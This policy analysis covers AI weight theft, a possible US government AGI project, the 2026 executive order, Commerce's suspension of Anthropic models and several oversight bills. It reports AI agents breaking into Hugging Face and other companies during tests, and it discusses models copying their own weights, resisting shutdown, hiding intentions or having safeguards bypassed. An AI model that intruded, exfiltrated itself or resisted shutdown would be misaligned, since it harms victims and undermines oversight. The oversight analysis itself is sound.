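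Government vetting carries its own risk. Brundage notes that Chinese hackers stole millions of clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. Those applications contain personal details that a spy could use to recruit or blackmail an employee.

### The case for a government project

The most extensive form of control would be a single state-backed project in which the leading researchers worked on classified models at guarded sites. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might contract with the companies, as it does with makers of military aircraft, while a few hundred researchers moved to a secure location. He did not expect outright nationalisation.

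He wanted to prevent theft, but he also thought it would be reckless to leave superintelligence under the control of a company's chief executive. He had more faith in a military chain of command and the limits set by the American constitution.

Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for the AI industry in obtaining supplies. Those measures would speed up development but would not necessarily make weights harder to steal.

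Safety advocates have their own reasons to consider a single project. It would have no American competitor to overtake it while it worked on safety, and it could pool the country's chips. Parrack estimates that pooling could raise the American advantage in research speed from about 1.9 times, comparing one company with a Chinese counterpart, to about 3 times, comparing the two countries. The project could use that advantage for safety work, but it would not be obliged to.

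### Whether one project is easier to protect

People disagree about whether a single Western AGI project would make theft harder. Supporters argue that the government would have less to defend, since only one set of software would need checking instead of three companies' somewhat different sets.

Critics reply that a government trying to beat China would add money, buildings and people as well as merging the existing companies. If it created one project with 1,000 employees in place of three laboratories with 100 each, a spy would have more people to bribe or deceive.

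A rough calculation suggests that the number of people with access to the weights matters more than the size of the project. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of passing them to a thief, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | People who can copy weights | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, everyone has access | 300 | 26% |
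| One project, everyone has access | 1,000 | 63% |
| Three laboratories, 50 people each | 150 | 14% |
| One project, 50 people | 50 | 5% |

A well-run project is safest in this example, but three careful companies are much safer than one careless project. The table also treats every leak as equal, even though a thief gets the best model in the country by robbing the national project and only one company's model by robbing one of the three companies.

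A national project might also attract attackers sooner. If its creation persuaded Chinese leaders that AI would decide the rivalry, they might make theft a priority before the project's defences were ready. An early theft would yield a weaker model, which would do less harm unless it could already speed up AI research. But neither supporters of a single project nor supporters of several can count on strong defences being ready in time.

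The critics also doubt that centralisation would do much against China in particular. Harder targets discourage every thief, but China is among the most capable and has more reason than most to keep trying. It would have even more reason if the American project left it little hope of winning through its own research. Theft would still be more difficult, so the critics' argument works only if China's extra motive outweighs the extra difficulty. If they are right, a single project would do more to keep models from criminals and smaller states than from China, which hawks fear most.

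### What secrecy could hide

Outsiders learned a great deal from the accidents of July 2026. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, though it did not yet know who. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agent had done it during a test that the company had deliberately run without some safeguards. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests mistakenly connected to the internet.

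If a classified project had run those tests, the victims could still have reported break-ins. But secrecy rules might have stopped the project from revealing that an AI system was responsible, and other developers, without that warning, might have kept running similar tests. Outside researchers would also have had less evidence about how such systems behave when nobody intends them to attack.

Companies can hide failures too, and a government project would at least have official inspectors and congressional committees with the right clearances, who could examine more than the public sees of a private company. But they could not easily ask outside experts whether the project's explanations made sense, and many of them would answer to the same leaders who wanted the project to succeed.

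Secrecy would also make it harder to challenge whoever controlled the project. Competitors, customers, courts and regulators can challenge a company that abuses its power. In a single state project, a few officials would control both the most capable model and the information needed to judge how they used it. Aschenbrenner's confidence in constitutional limits depends on courts and legislators being able to find out what the executive is doing.

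A state project might also race harder, because it wouldn't need to earn revenue and its leaders might regard a Chinese victory as worse than an accident. When President Trump announced a task force on AI in October 2026, he said its job was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He argued that the United States should not back away while other countries continued, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

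Their statements show how this administration might run a project, but another might run it differently. A government that controlled all frontier development could stop it with one order, and could offer China a mutual slowdown that no company could promise. The effect on the race therefore depends heavily on who is in charge, and a safety advocate who supported a national project could not choose its leaders.

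### The voluntary order of June 2026

The Trump administration has not created a national project, but during 2026 it moved from leaving developers alone to reviewing their models. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. But the order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), expressly denies agencies any authority to create mandatory licensing or approval for new models.

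Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". A model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

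The order's stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft, but it sets no standard for how a company guards its weights. Its clearest security conditions for frontier models apply to the government's own access, which must include protections for confidentiality and against hackers and disloyal insiders. Those conditions make sense because each additional organisation with access to a model gives thieves another place to attack. The framework that officials completed in August did ask developers to keep a model in a high-security environment during its review, but it was also voluntary.

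The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but notes that it creates an extensive system for examining models before release. Much of that system is hidden from the public. Lau and colleagues report that by late July the White House had shared draft standards with the leading companies but had not published them. Classified tests may be hard to avoid, since a published test of hacking ability could show attackers what to try. But when tests are classified, outside researchers can't tell whether the NSA has set its threshold sensibly.

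### The letter to Anthropic

The government can also act without a developer's consent. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

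Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and it considered the order a misunderstanding.

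Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from enemies, but it also cut off allied users, some of whom relied on the models to defend their networks.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, and to foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. In his second letter he said, without elaborating, that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the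 next day. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce had acted alone, withdrawing two products worldwide with a private letter. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) mentions that suspicion without endorsing it, and says Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was and how a company could remove it.

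The episode also makes the June order look less voluntary. That same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products in one evening.

### An order about access, not theft

The Commerce directive restricted who could send questions to Anthropic's models but did not require the company to protect its weights better. The legal basis for the restriction was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

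The Commerce Department would have a stronger case for controlling access to a model's weights than access to its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it to that person's country. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that the answer is an export of the model, but an employee who can copy the weights has access to the technology itself.

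The government may therefore already be able to restrict which foreign employees handle a company's weights. A hawk might want it to use that power widely, but a rule covering every foreign employee who worked with a model would recreate the problem Brundage identifies with universal clearances. Limiting the rule to people who can copy the file would protect the weights, which matter most, and do much less harm to research.

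### Auditors by the end of December

The task force Trump announced on 4 October is called the Super Intelligence Force. Besides Clayton, its leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), it has no statutory authority, so it can't order a company to do anything. It has 120 days to report to the president, until about the beginning of February 2027.

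Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a rule would bear directly on weight theft. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy approved by Congress.

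On 3 December members of the force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

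These controls are meant to keep models from behaving in unintended ways, such as entering computer systems without permission. They would address the risk of theft by the AI system itself, but CNA mentions no commitment to protect weights from spies and no duty to publish the auditors' findings. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to that agency's methods as a model for AI. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish audited accounts, so following that example closely would mean publishing at least part of an AI audit.

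A company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over that auditor. The evaluators Anthropic has invited to work inside the company may see more than an auditor who visits occasionally, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow embedded evaluators in at least some form, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. Both arrangements depend on the companies' continued consent.

### What Congress might require

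Several bills would replace voluntary cooperation with legal duties. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that it would require developers to give the NSA access to a powerful model before its first release or after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

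The FRONTIER Act relies more on public disclosure and private inspectors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, after releasing an earlier draft with Trahan. Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

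Trahan has been revising the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override state laws only where they are weaker.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced a narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have to report a theft of weights, a model that resisted being shut down, or other dangerous discoveries to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours.

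| Bill | Who inspects | What developers disclose | Who can stop a model | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, before release | The model, its training, safety tests and release plans, to the NSA | The NSA in effect, since release generally depends on following its recommendations | No standard reported |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Independent organisations | Information for the public, and reports of safety and cybersecurity incidents | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Reports of cybersecurity incidents |
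| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Independent organisations, with audits of AI that builds AI | More incident reports, and the use of AI to build AI | No change reported | No new standard reported |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No routine inspection | Dangerous capabilities and incidents, to Commerce | Nobody | Reports of theft or unauthorised access |

Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would give the testing to a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also sets technical standards. It would ban software designed to bypass a model's safety controls. A thief would ignore the ban, while researchers who test safeguards by trying to break them might need an exemption. (In November, three House members released an outline of a separate bill with the same name.)

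The bills differ over unreleased models, which are the most valuable ones to steal. As MeriTalk describes it, the NSA's review begins when a developer wants to release or deploy a model, so a company might first use one for its own research for months. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also covers development and internal use. That would suit a safety advocate who worries about AI systems building their successors in private, but Commerce could use the power only if officials knew what the company was doing.

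An order to stop a model also works only on the copies its developer controls. This would limit the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Lawmakers who want this power to last therefore need model weights to be secure, but none of these bills appears to set a minimum standard for securing them.

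Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. The NSA has better information about foreign hackers than private testers do, but it also has reasons to value a model that hacks well, and might be reluctant to publicise what it finds. An independent organisation has fewer such conflicts.

Anthropic supports a legal power to block dangerous releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Khanna, who asked the companies about theft in his letter, supports much stronger limits. He co-sponsored a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency is in place to protect the public.

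Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass.

### Keeping weights secret without hiding incidents

A law could require companies both to guard their weights and to report accidents, because most of what the public needs to know about an accident would not help a thief. If a model tried to copy its weights to an outside server, the developer could report which model it was, what it tried to do, whether it succeeded and how serious the consequences were, without revealing the weights. The exact weakness the model used would help an attacker, but the developer could publish it after fixing it, as software companies often do.

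Moran's bill comes close to this arrangement. It would make both weight theft and loss of control reportable, while protecting any classified or security-relevant information in the reports. But the reports would go to Commerce, which could share them with intelligence agencies and the police. Outside researchers would learn little unless the law also required a public summary. Whoever decided what was too sensitive to publish might be tempted to withhold embarrassing information too, so the law would need clear limits on what could be withheld and independent review of those decisions.

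Keeping training methods secret is more likely to obscure a model's risks than keeping its weights secret. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned to hide its intentions may need to know how the company trained it. A hawk may want that method kept secret because it could save China years of work. If the government classified it, independent evaluators would need clearances, and many good ones would not qualify. Embedded evaluators could study the method confidentially and publish only their conclusions, but other researchers could not fully check their reasoning. Brundage's preference for guarding weights over most methods therefore makes outside scrutiny easier, because evaluators can learn how a model was trained and test how it behaves without being able to copy the model.

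Commerce could have made some of the information in the June letter public. It could have explained what kind of danger it saw, what evidence it had and what Anthropic needed to do, without revealing a working method for bypassing Fable's safeguards, which could have helped attackers. Just Security argues that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

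The theft of a dangerous model would be the hardest case. Intelligence officials might want to say nothing, so the thieves wouldn't learn how much the United States knew. Hospitals, software companies and other governments would want an immediate warning, because someone might use the model against them without its safeguards. A law could let officials delay the announcement for a fixed period, but even a few days might be too long if the thieves planned to publish the weights or use them at once.
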